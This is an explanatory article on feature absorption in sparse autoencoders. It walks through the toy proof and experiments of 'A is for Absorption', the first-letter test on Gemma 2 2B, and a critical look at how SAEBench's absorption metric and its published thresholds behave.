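# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders and the first-letter test that measures it

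## What feature absorption is and why training for sparsity produces it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can interpret. Feature absorption is a fault in which a part that seems to track a general concept, such as "this word starts with S", doesn't activate on some words that fit. A more specific part, such as one for the word "short", represents the concept in its place. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the fault in *A is for Absorption*, traced it to how SAEs are trained, and built a test for it from a simple spelling task.

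Chanin and colleagues wrote the paper at LASR Labs, a London AI safety research programme, where Joseph Bloom of Decode Research supervised the team. They posted it in September 2024, along with a shorter summary on the forum LessWrong. Satvik Golechha became a co-author later, and in December 2025 the team gave an oral presentation of the work at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

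### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model reads a token (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. These numbers are hard to interpret one by one because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. If only a few concepts are present on any one token, it should be possible to find the directions and describe each activation as a sum of a few of them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to do this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, attributes their appeal to letting researchers inspect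 concepts and intervene on them at a finer grain than whole layers or attention heads.

An SAE's encoder takes an activation *a* and computes *z* = ReLU(*E·a* + *b*), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Its decoder then approximates the activation as *â* = *D·z* + *c*. Each entry of *z* is called a latent, and each latent has two directions. Its row of *E* determines when it fires, and its column of *D* is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it does. Absorption depends on the fact that, in most SAEs, training sets the row and the column separately.

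Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ · Σ|*zᵢ*|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents and is weighted by λ. Without a constraint on sparsity, a wide SAE could copy its input with most of its latents active, and researchers would learn nothing from it. Newer designs often enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest latents on each token, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest ones across a whole batch, so *k* is the average number kept per token.

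Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that someone has to check separately whether the SAE has recovered the right underlying structure. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts. People who use SAEs hope that the sparsest accurate description will also be the one in terms of real concepts, but in absorption it isn't.

Chanin and colleagues use "feature" only for a concept that the language model represents, and "latent" for a unit of the SAE, which may or may not track a feature. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, which makes absorption hard to describe. The width of an SAE is its total number of latents. Its L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

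One can score a latent as a classifier. For a "starts with S" latent, precision is the share of its firings that fall on words starting with S, and recall is the share of words starting with S on which it fires. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean. People usually decide what a latent means by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly, which gives some idea of its precision but almost none of its recall. Chanin and colleagues found that earlier work had mostly not examined recall, which absorption lowers.

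Measuring a latent's recall requires an independent standard for what the model represents. Chanin and colleagues use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples. If the probe detects "starts with S" in the activation for a word but the latent does not activate, the latent missed information that was present. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only *k* latents of the SAE. They choose these latents by training a probe under an L1 penalty and keeping the *k* with the largest weights. Raising *k* one step at a time shows whether a concept is spread over several latents. A probe only establishes that information is present, so they use ablation to test whether the model's answer depends on a particular latent. They set the latent to zero, run the rest of the model, and record how far the model's preference for the right answer falls.

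### Splitting and absorption

Researchers already knew that the latents of an SAE change with its width. A narrow SAE may have one latent for mathematics, while a wider one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a "starts with L" latent that splits into one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. Splitting is mostly harmless, because each new latent still has a clear meaning and together they cover everything the original did. Whether the split or unsplit version is more useful depends on what you want to learn.

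In feature absorption, the latent for a specific feature absorbs a more general feature that always accompanies it. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so the feature "short" never appears without the feature "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues call such a pair a hierarchy, with "starts with S" as the parent and "short" as the child. A readable SAE would have one latent for each, and both would fire on the word "short". But they found, first in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, a "starts with S" latent that fired on other S-words and not on "short". The latent for "short" fired without it, and its decoder direction contained a portion of the "starts with S" direction.

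The reconstruction does not suffer, because the absorbing latent still carries the S information. But the main latent, which a researcher would label "starts with S", actually fires on words that start with S except "short" and perhaps some others, and its strongest examples don't show the exceptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive latent is not evidence that the information is absent. With spelling, one can check the answer against a dictionary. Chanin and colleagues worry more about someone who relies on a latent to track bias or deceptive behaviour.

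### Why absorption lowers the loss

On the word "short", the readable SAE activates two latents and the absorbing SAE activates one. Informally, if both reconstruct the activation equally well, the sparsity penalty favors the absorbing SAE because it is sparser.

Chanin and colleagues make this exact for a single pair of features. Let f₁ be the direction of the parent and f₂ the direction of the child, both of length one and at right angles to each other. Each feature has strength exactly 1 when it is present, and the child never occurs alone, so the part of the input that concerns this pair is f₁ + f₂, or f₁, or nothing. They then write down a family of SAEs without bias terms, with a dial *d* that runs from 0 to 1:

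- Latent 1, for the parent, has encoder row f₁ − *d*·f₂ and decoder column f₁.
- Latent 2, for the child, has encoder row f₂ and decoder column f₂ + *d*·f₁.

At *d* = 0 this is the readable solution, and at *d* = 1 absorption is complete. A latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder row with the input, with negative values set to zero, so there are three cases to consider. The probability that parent and child occur together is p₁₁, and the probability that the parent occurs alone is p₁₀.

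| Input | Probability | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ + f₂ | p₁₁ | 1 − *d* | 1 | (1 − *d*)f₁ + (f₂ + *d*·f₁) = f₁ + f₂ |
| f₁ | p₁₀ | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| neither | 1 − p₁₁ − p₁₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row for any *d*, because latent 2 supplies exactly as much of the parent direction as latent 1 stops supplying. The expected L1 penalty is p₁₁(2 − *d*) + p₁₀, which falls as *d* rises if the child ever occurs. More absorption therefore means a lower loss whenever λ is above zero.

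Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. (The toy experiment below uses these rates.) Then p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, and the sparsity penalty falls by a sixth, from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, with no loss of accuracy.

Part of the reduction in the L1 penalty arises because the set-up lets decoder columns vary in length. At *d* = 1 the decoder column of latent 2 is f₂ + f₁, which has length √2, and a longer column lets a latent contribute the same amount to the reconstruction with a smaller activation. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, notes that scaling the activations down and the decoder up can shrink the L1 penalty towards zero unless the columns are constrained. A common remedy is to fix every column at length one. Chanin and colleagues do not work out that version,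 so the following arithmetic is an addition to theirs. With unit columns, latent 2 has to fire at about 1.41 instead of 1, and the penalty under full absorption is 0.05 × 1.41 + 0.20, or about 0.27. The reduction is some 40% smaller, but the penalty still falls at every step from *d* = 0 to *d* = 1.

The encoder row of latent 1 explains how the "starts with S" latent can fail to fire on a word like "snake", even though the word's activation contains the "starts with S" direction and the probe finds it there. A latent's encoder row can differ from the feature that the latent writes. At *d* = 1 the row is f₁ − f₂, and its dot product with f₁ + f₂ is 1 − 1 = 0. The latent adds the evidence for S and subtracts the evidence for this particular word. It could subtract other words in the same way, and a space with thousands of dimensions probably has room for many such exceptions. The decoder column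 remains f₁, so someone who inspects only what the latent writes will see nothing odd. Tying the weights, which forces the row and the column to be the same, prevents this in small toy models. However, according to *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, tied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B still seemed to show absorption or something close to it.

### Whether training ends up there

The proof compares SAEs within one hand-built family. It does not rule out a quite different solution that is better still, and it does not show that gradient descent from random weights will reach any member of the family. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about training assumes the SAE takes these forms.

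Their toy experiments partly close the gap. They built artificial 50-dimensional activations from four features, all at right angles to one another and each with strength 1. Feature 0 was present 25% of the time, and each of the other three was present 5% of the time. They trained an SAE with four latents and an ordinary L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations. This is about as easy as the problem gets, since the features do not overlap and the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features.

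When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, with one latent for each. Features 0 and 1 still occurred together on about 1.25% of inputs (the product of their rates), so occasional overlap is evidently not enough to cause absorption. The next run differed only in that feature 1 never occurred without feature 0; its overall rate was still 5%. In the new SAE, one latent had a decoder column that matched feature 0 perfectly, but it fired on feature 0 only when feature 1 was absent. A second latent detected feature 1 and output the sum of features 0 and 1. Ordinary training had therefore produced the *d* = 1 solution from the proof. The latents for features 2 and 3, which were not part of the hierarchy, were still clean.

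Real features vary in strength, so the team next varied the parent's strength. They found what they call partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires alongside the child's latent, but weakly. With the child at full strength, the main latent fired at 0.22 when the parent's strength was 1.0, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. This happens because an absorbing latent writes parent and child in a fixed ratio. When the input contains more of the parent than that ratio provides, the main latent supplies the rest. Below a parent strength of about 0.78, extrapolating from the first two readings, the main latent has nothing to add. Even when the main latent fires weakly, the sparsity penalty is still smaller than it would be for two separate latents firing at full strength. A test that counts absorption only when the main latent is completely silent will therefore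 miss some of it.

Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. In the proof's family, a child that occurred without its parent would be reconstructed as f₂ + *d*·f₁, with a squared error of *d*², so each such case penalizes absorption. Chanin and colleagues had feature 1, the child, occur without feature 0, the parent, in 5% of its appearances, and training produced partial absorption. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present. The strength of the sparsity penalty also matters. In another run of this toy setting, with an L1 coefficient four times as large, the parent's latent did not fire at all when the two features occurred together.

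To test whether absorption depends on the L1 penalty, which is also known to shrink the activations of latents that should fire strongly, the team tried a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 term, on a slightly larger problem with twelve features. The parent was present 40% of the time, the child on 60% of those occasions, and each of the other ten features 15% of the time. Absorption appeared again, just as clearly. These rates put 2.14 features on the average input, while the paper's text gives *k*, the average number of latents allowed to fire per input, as 2 (a figure caption has 12, which looks like a slip). An SAE with a separate latent for each feature would therefore slightly exceed the limit, while one that folds the parent into the child needs only 1.90 latents on average. The experiment shows that absorption can arise from a limit on the number of active latents without an L1 penalty,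 but the limit here was just tight enough to make absorption worthwhile. It doesn't show what happens when *k* is well above the number of features present.

Later theory addresses the other gap in the proof, which is that better solutions might exist outside the family. Dorrell studies an idealised problem that keeps the L1 penalty and the unit-length columns but drops the encoder, so each input gets the best possible latent activations. Dorrell derives a condition that any optimal set of latents must meet, which is roughly that when one latent is off, the others must still vary over a wide enough range. A faithful pair of latents for a parent and child, such as "dog" and "labrador", fails this condition because "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off. The pair is therefore not a stable solution at any nonzero angle between their directions. Absorption fixes this by turning the pair into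 two categories that never overlap, "labrador" and "dog of some other kind". Splitting also fixes it, and Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the above".

This result is stronger than the 2024 proof because it does not assume what form the solution takes. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell does not derive it for any particular encoder. There is some evidence that it holds in practice. In an SAE for the small language model GPT-2, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text the SAE was trained on and found none that violated the condition. On French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, some pairs did violate it, and these tended to be parent-child pairs.

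Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain absorption differently. They prove that when concepts are hierarchical, absorption patterns can occur at partial minima, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss, so training can get stuck there. Their example is an SAE with one latent for border collies and another for all other dog breeds. The proof uses an approximation of the loss that holds only when features are very rare, and it leaves out the sparsity penalty.

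If absorption happens because training gets stuck short of the best solution, better optimisation should reduce it. If Dorrell is right, better optimisation leads to absorption, and only a change in the objective or the architecture will help. Both accounts could be true of a large SAE, but the toy experiments fit Dorrell's better, because the SAE that absorbed its parent feature had found a solution with lower loss than the readable one, by the arithmetic of the 2024 proof.

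## The first-letter experiments on language models

Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption while trying to explain a disappointing result. They had set out to measure how well SAE latents match the concepts in a language model, so they needed a concept with a known correct label for every token. They used the first letter of a word because people can disagree about how to label a concept like deception.

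A language model receives each token as a single unit rather than as a string of letters, so it has to learn spelling from its training text. Gemma 2 2B has learned enough for the first-letter test. It identifies the first letter of both short and long tokens with high accuracy, though it gets worse at spelling out whole tokens as they get longer.

### The set-up

The experiments use words that are single tokens and contain only English letters, with or without a leading space. The prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. Chanin and colleagues record the activation at the token "dog" in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They train the linear probes on 80% of the words and test both the probes and the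 SAEs on the other 20%.

Most of the SAEs came from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a free collection that covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with several levels of L0 for each layer and width. Chanin and colleagues used all the residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents (16k and 65k). These are JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent fires only when its input exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. Their loss penalises the number of active latents rather than the sum of their activations, and their decoder columns all have length one. So neither an L1 penalty nor stretched decoder columns can be the cause of any absorption found in them.

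The first version of the paper, from September 2024, tested only these SAEs. For the later revision, the team trained its own SAEs with an ordinary L1 penalty on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It also trained TopK SAEs on Llama.

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. When the team runs the rest of the model on a reconstruction, they add the reconstruction error back in, so inserting the SAE doesn't change the model's output until they switch off a latent.

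### No latent matched the probe

For each letter, the team picked the latent whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out. Choosing the latent with a k-sparse probe at *k* = 1 gave almost the same results, so the selection method probably matters little.

No SAE matched the linear probe at classifying first letters. The first-letter latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and about 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as the right settings, because the best L0 varies by letter. Rare letters such as Z scored best at the lowest L0 available.

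It is reasonable to compare SAE latents with the probe, although one may object that only the probe learned from labelled examples of the task. The 2024 version argues that a latent counts as interpretable only if it behaves as a person would expect after looking at its activations. The latents tested look like first-letter detectors and were not picked at random, so a person would expect them to detect first letters.

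The team also tested whether the model uses these latents. They switched off the latent for a word's true first letter, set the latent for another letter to its usual strength, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. It often did with the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9. But the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others, which the averages obscured. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off a latent that is already inactive has no effect, but the team did not test that explanation directly.

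### The word "short"

The team used a single word to distinguish between several possible causes of low recall. In the Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 with 16k latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In a prompt with a series of S-words, it fired on every one except "short".

The model did represent the first letter of "short", since the probe classified the word correctly and the model could identify its first letter.

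Another latent, number 1085, did fire. It responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation), about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly as the main latent does, presumably on other S-words, since the main latent was at zero here. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by its cosine similarity with the probe, so latent 1085 contributed about as much "starts with S" as the main latent does when it fires.

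This still doesn't show that the model relies on latent 1085 for its answer. The model might have got the S from a different latent or from the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. So the team switched off each latent in turn and measured the change in

*m* = *g*[*y*] − mean of *g*[*l*] over the 25 wrong letters *l*

where *g* is the model's raw score (its logit) for a letter and *y* is the correct letter. Switching off latent 1085 lowered *m* by more than 6. For every other latent the effect was well below 0.5. If the S had come mainly from elsewhere, removing this one latent could not have done so much damage.

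Latent 1085 also carries whatever else the model represents about the word "short", so later layers might instead compute the first letter from the identity of the word. To test this, the team removed the component of the latent that lies along the probe direction and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" component, which the SAE had put inside a latent that people would label "short".

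Absorbing latents usually correspond to one word, but Bloom described a latent for "assistance" that also fired weakly on "help" and had absorbed the first-letter features for both A and H.

### From one word to a rate

To count such cases across hundreds of SAEs, Chanin and colleagues turned the case study into a procedure, which they run for each letter:

1. Find the main latents. Train k-sparse probes with *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 15. Each added latent counts as another main latent if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
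2. Collect the test words that the linear probe classifies correctly and on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. For each of these words, estimate the ablation effect of every latent.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
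5. Divide the number of absorbed words (scaled up if step 2 took a sample) by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

The first step keeps ordinary feature splitting from being counted as absorption. In a 16k SAE at layer 0, for example, one latent tracks capital L and another tracks lowercase l. Using both latents instead of one raises the F1 score by about 0.08, and each latent after that adds less than 0.01. Both therefore count as main latents, and a lowercase word is not counted as "absorbed" just because the capital-L latent is inactive. A latent for a single word, such as "short", covers so few of the S-words in the vocabulary that it barely changes the score.

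In step 3, the team uses integrated gradients to estimate the effect of switching off each latent, because actually switching off every latent for every word would be slow. This method adds up the model's sensitivity to a latent along a path from zero to the latent's actual value.

The denominator in step 5 is all the words the probe gets right, including those the main latents catch. Suppose the probe gets 1,000 S-words right, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of the 150 pass step 4. The absorption rate is 6%, even though absorption accounts for 40% of the misses. An SAE could also have very poor recall and an absorption rate near zero if its main latents miss words for some other reason.

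The team chose the three thresholds by inspecting the data, which invites the suspicion that other choices would give other results. Their defence is that each one sits inside a wide range of values that would work about as well:

| Threshold | Value used | Range said to work | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in F1 for a new main latent | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Real splits usually add 0.05 to 0.1, other latents under 0.01 |
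| Cosine similarity with the probe | 0.025 | just above 0 to 0.05 | A cheap filter; most absorbing latents score 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Lead over the next latent's effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 | Picks out cases where one latent clearly dominates |

They also tried using the highest-scoring wrong letter in *m* instead of the mean over the wrong letters. In the first four layers, the curve of absorption against L0 kept nearly the same shape, and absorption rates were slightly lower with the mean.

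The cosine threshold is a weak test of meaning. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and about one random direction in nine in that space would have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, though the "short" latent's 0.12 would almost never occur by chance. Step 4 therefore relies almost entirely on the ablation. The procedure also omits the last check from the case study, in which the team removed the probe direction and ablated again, so in some of the words it counts, the dominant latent could matter for a reason other than the S it carries. There are probably few such words, since most absorbing latents score well above the threshold.

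### Where absorption appeared

Absorption appeared in every SAE the team tested, including the L1 and TopK SAEs on Qwen and Llama, so it is not peculiar to JumpReLU or Gemma. The team had the computing power to train only a few L1 and TopK SAEs, too few to rank the designs.

Within Gemma Scope, wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. The rates varied widely by letter but showed no obvious pattern by layer, and different SAEs absorbed different letters. Absorption also occurred in latents with high recall, so a latent with a good overall score can still have exceptions. The comparison by width is slightly flawed because Lieberum and colleagues trained the 65k SAEs on 8 billion tokens and the 16k ones on 4 billion, but a later replication suggests that the trend is real.

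*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first-letter test on 36 other SAEs for a Gemma model, half ReLU and half TopK, using a variant of the measure that needs no ablation. Absorption again rose with width and sparsity. It reached 22–32% in the 65k TopK SAEs with an L0 of 20 to 40, but was at most 2.4% in every TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more. It never exceeded 7.8% in the ReLU SAEs.

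The table shows how the main latent changes with width and L0 in four of their TopK SAEs. The figures are averages over the 26 letters, and the last row is a simple count that uses neither ablation nor a cosine threshold.

| | 4k latents, L0 40 | 65k latents, L0 40 | 65k latents, L0 160 | 65k latents, L0 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the main latent | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| F1 of the main latent | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
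| Share of a letter's words on which a more specific latent fires and no main latent does | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

At an L0 of 40, going from 4k to 65k latents raises the absorption rate from 2% to 35%. Raising L0 to 640 eliminates absorption, but the main latent for a letter then fires on at least half the words beginning with each of about nine different letters, which makes it useless as a detector. An L0 of 160 leaves little absorption, but precision is only 0.42, so tuning L0 doesn't solve the problem.

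Across the TopK SAEs, the simple count correlates at 0.975 with the measure based on the probe, so a ranking of SAEs by absorption doesn't seem to depend much on the exact cut-offs for direction and contribution.

Zhang and colleagues found that in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's words, yet no other latent had absorbed the words they missed. These SAEs had no latent that properly represented the letter. Low recall is therefore not enough to show that more specific latents have absorbed the missing examples, and Chanin and colleagues offer absorption only as a partial explanation for it.

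Zhang and colleagues also looked at why the main latent doesn't fire. In the toy proof, its encoder row subtracts the child's direction, leaving its input at zero. In the TopK SAEs, the input was usually still positive but too weak to make the top *k*. At *k* = 20, it was positive on 85–96% of the words where only a specific latent fired, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The encoder rows of the two latents were also nearly at right angles, whereas in the proof their cosine would be about −0.7 at full absorption. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the directions of the encoder rows don't explain the pattern. That may be too strong, because a main latent with a hundred exceptions of equal size would need a cosine of only about −0.1 with each. But the two-latent account clearly doesn't apply unchanged to a large TopK SAE.

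### What the rate misses

The 2024 measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, attention copies the first letter from the word's token to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. After that, switching off a latent at the word's token has almost no effect, whether or not the latent absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues think absorption continues in the later layers. They accepted this limitation because they wanted to prove that absorption exists, using evidence that the model uses the absorbing latent. They suggested that others could instead measure the latent's contribution along the probe direction, though this would not provide the same causal evidence.

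The measure also requires every main latent to be completely inactive and one other latent to dominate, so it misses partial absorption and cases where two or three latents jointly represent the letter. The team therefore regards the rate as a conservative baseline and probably an underestimate, which seems right. The size of the underestimate may depend on the SAE. Gemma Scope's penalty is the same whether a latent fires weakly or strongly, so there is little benefit in weakening a main latent without turning it off. An L1 penalty falls with any reduction in activation, so partial absorption may be more common in SAEs trained with one. Bloom has said that the team did see partial cases in the Gemma experiments.

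When the team posted their summary on LessWrong, one commenter wondered whether spelling might be too unusual an ability to represent typical language model behaviour, though the commenter found it somewhat reassuring that SAEs have first-letter latents at all. The team replied that nothing in the explanation is specific to letters. They expected absorption wherever a common feature accompanies rarer ones, for instance with a "noun" latent and latents for "dogs" and "cats". They also pointed to meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. A meta-SAE can break a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E", so specific latents seem to carry general concepts of many kinds.

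These are good reasons to expect absorption elsewhere, but they give little indication of how much. Spelling is close to a worst case for an SAE. A word that starts with S does so every time it appears, so the child feature never occurs without its parent. The parent also has thousands of possible children, many of them common enough to get their own latent. Most concepts have looser boundaries, and a child may sometimes occur without its parent. Absorption was only partial in the toy experiments when this happened, so the rates for first letters may well be higher than those for most concepts.

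## How SAEBench changed the metric, and how far its scores can be trusted

Researchers usually judge a new SAE design by how accurately it reconstructs activations at a given L0. By that standard, a design can look better because it absorbs more. Partly for this reason, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations, and ran it on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, which they had trained on the same data. Some evaluations test whether a single latent can classify a topic, or whether switching off a few latents removes one concept without affecting others. Chanin and Demian Till implemented the absorption test, which keeps the first-letter task but measures absorption differently.

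### Projection in place of ablation

The 2024 measure relies on ablation, so it fails in later layers. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a test that works at every layer. They had also inspected SAEs by hand and found that in some, most absorption was partial or shared among several latents, which the 2024 measure misses.

The new test treats the direction of a letter's linear probe, **p**, as the model's own direction for that letter. It takes an activation's projection on **p** as the amount of the letter the activation contains, and calculates each latent's contribution to that amount as it did for the word "short". The test doesn't require running the rest of the model, but it gives no causal evidence.

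Finding the main latents works almost as before, with k-sparse probes and the same 0.03 threshold for splits, though *k* now stops at 10. For each test word, let *P* be the projection of the model's activation on **p**, *M* the total contribution of the main latents, and *A* the total contribution of the absorbing latents. A word counts towards absorption if:

1. the probe classifies it correctly;
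2. *M* is less than *P*, so the main latents don't account for all of the letter;
3. *A*/*P* reaches a minimum share. A latent can count towards *A* only if its contribution is positive and its cosine similarity with **p** reaches a minimum, and there is a cap on how many latents can count.

The word's score is then

*A* / (*A* + *M*)

and every other word scores 0. The score for a letter is the average over the words that the probe gets right.

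Suppose *P* is 10, the main latents supply 3 and other latents supply 5. The score is 5/8, or 0.625. The 2024 measure would not count this word as absorption, because a main latent fired.

### What the published settings let in

The paper's table of settings lists a minimum share of 0, a minimum cosine of −1 and a cap equal to the total number of latents in the SAE. Every pair of directions has a cosine of at least −1, so these settings remove all three restrictions in condition 3. Any latent outside the main set counts as absorbing if it has a positive contribution, whatever it represents.

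This can give a high score to a main latent that works well. Suppose *P* is again 10 and the main latents supply 9. A few unrelated latents add 3, and others subtract 2. The formula ignores the subtraction, so the score is 3/12, or 0.25. If the main latents supplied 10 instead, condition 2 would fail and the score would drop to 0.

Chance contributions of this kind could be large. About half of all random directions in the activation space of Gemma 2 2B have a positive cosine with the probe, averaging about 0.017. At an L0 of 80, about 40 latents would then have positive cosines that add up to about 0.7, as much as a good first-letter latent has by itself. This estimate is rough, because real latents are not random directions and don't all fire equally strongly. But it suggests that scores calculated with these settings should tend to rise with L0, whereas Karvonen and colleagues report that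 they fall.

So the settings in the table may not be the ones used to produce the results. Karvonen and colleagues' beta version, released in December 2024, was much stricter. It looked for words that the main latents failed to classify, and required another latent to have a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe and to supply at least 40% of the projection. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new SAE design, still gives 0.025 and 0.4 as the SAEBench settings. Yet the software's page on PyPI, the public Python package index, describes the default settings as those of the published paper. Absorption scores from different papers may not be comparable unless both papers state their thresholds.

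### Two scores for the same SAE

The software reports two absorption figures. The "absorption fraction" corresponds to the formula above, and "full absorption" is a count of words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. *Feature Hedging* (2025), a later paper by Chanin, says the basic SAEBench measure detects words on which the main latents fail and other latents fire in their place. It describes the fraction as an addition that detects partial absorption. Full absorption is therefore probably the beta rule, or something close to it.

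A results file from April 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives both figures for each letter. The file covers an SAE with about 33,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It is a Matryoshka SAE, a design that trains nested subsets of latents to reconstruct the input on their own. For S, 160 of the 2,860 words count as full absorption, a rate of 5.6%, and the absorption fraction is 0.084. The fraction is 0.207 for C but only 0.005 for A. The overall figure is a plain average over the 26 letters, so the 103 words for X count as much as the 2,860 for S.

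The same file gives another reason to doubt the published settings. For V, four of 795 words count as full absorption, but the average fraction is exactly zero. When the main latents are inactive on a word and another latent represents the letter, the published formula and settings give that word a score of 1, so the average would have to be above zero. The same mismatch occurs for Z, where one word counts as full absorption. The code that produced this file seems to have applied a stricter condition to the fraction.

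The two figures can also rank SAEs in opposite orders. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) compares a pretrained SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one trained from scratch on a pruned copy of the model, in which some weights are set to zero. The table shows the paper's results for the residual stream. It also includes the Hugging Face file above, another Hugging Face file for a different Matryoshka release, and the entry for a Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of about 80 on Neuronpedia, which hosts the SAEBench results browser.

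| SAE for Gemma 2 2B | Layer | Absorption fraction | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, 33k latents | 12 | 0.052 | 0.037 |
| Matryoshka, different release | 19 | 0.176 | 0.152 |
| Gemma Scope, 16k latents | 12 | not listed | 0.08 |
| Pretrained SAE in the pruning study | 12 | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| SAE trained on the pruned model | 12 | 0.355 | 0.001 |

The SAE trained on the pruned model has almost no full absorption, but its absorption fraction is more than three times that of the pretrained SAE. This could be severe partial absorption, in which the main latents nearly always fire, but so weakly that other latents carry a third of the letter's signal. The fraction could also include unrelated latents that happen to point slightly towards the probe. The averages alone don't distinguish between these explanations. The SAE also splits letters more, with 2.4 main latents per letter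 compared with 1.2 for the pretrained one.

The layer 19 figures show that the projection test can give readings in layers where the 2024 measure can't. They are not evidence that absorption increases with depth, because the two Matryoshka SAEs come from different releases.

The direction of the scale also causes confusion. The SAEBench paper plots one minus the absorption score, so higher is better on all its charts, while the results files and the beta charts use the absorption score itself, where lower is better. The pruning study's tables also use raw absorption, but one of its figure captions wrongly describes higher absorption as a sign of better interpretability.

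### Which SAEs scored best

The main comparison in SAEBench uses SAEs with 65k latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption, and ReLU SAEs, the original design with an L1 penalty, had the most. Karvonen and colleagues report a 30–40% advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on the evaluations that separated the designs most clearly, including absorption. They show the absorption scores only as points on charts. The advantage is clearest at an L0 of 40 to 200. Above 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others across the whole suite.

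Accurate reconstruction did not predict low absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, preserved the model's predictions better than P-anneal SAEs, which change the form of the sparsity penalty during training. But P-anneal SAEs consistently had less absorption.

Absorption fell as L0 rose. It increased between 4k and 65k latents in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the wider ones, unlike those in Gemma Scope, did not benefit from more data. But a wide SAE may need more data to train equally well. Karvonen and colleagues also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and again found more absorption in the wider ones. These trends agree with those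 from the 2024 measure and from the replication by Zhang and colleagues, so they don't seem to depend on the details of the formula.

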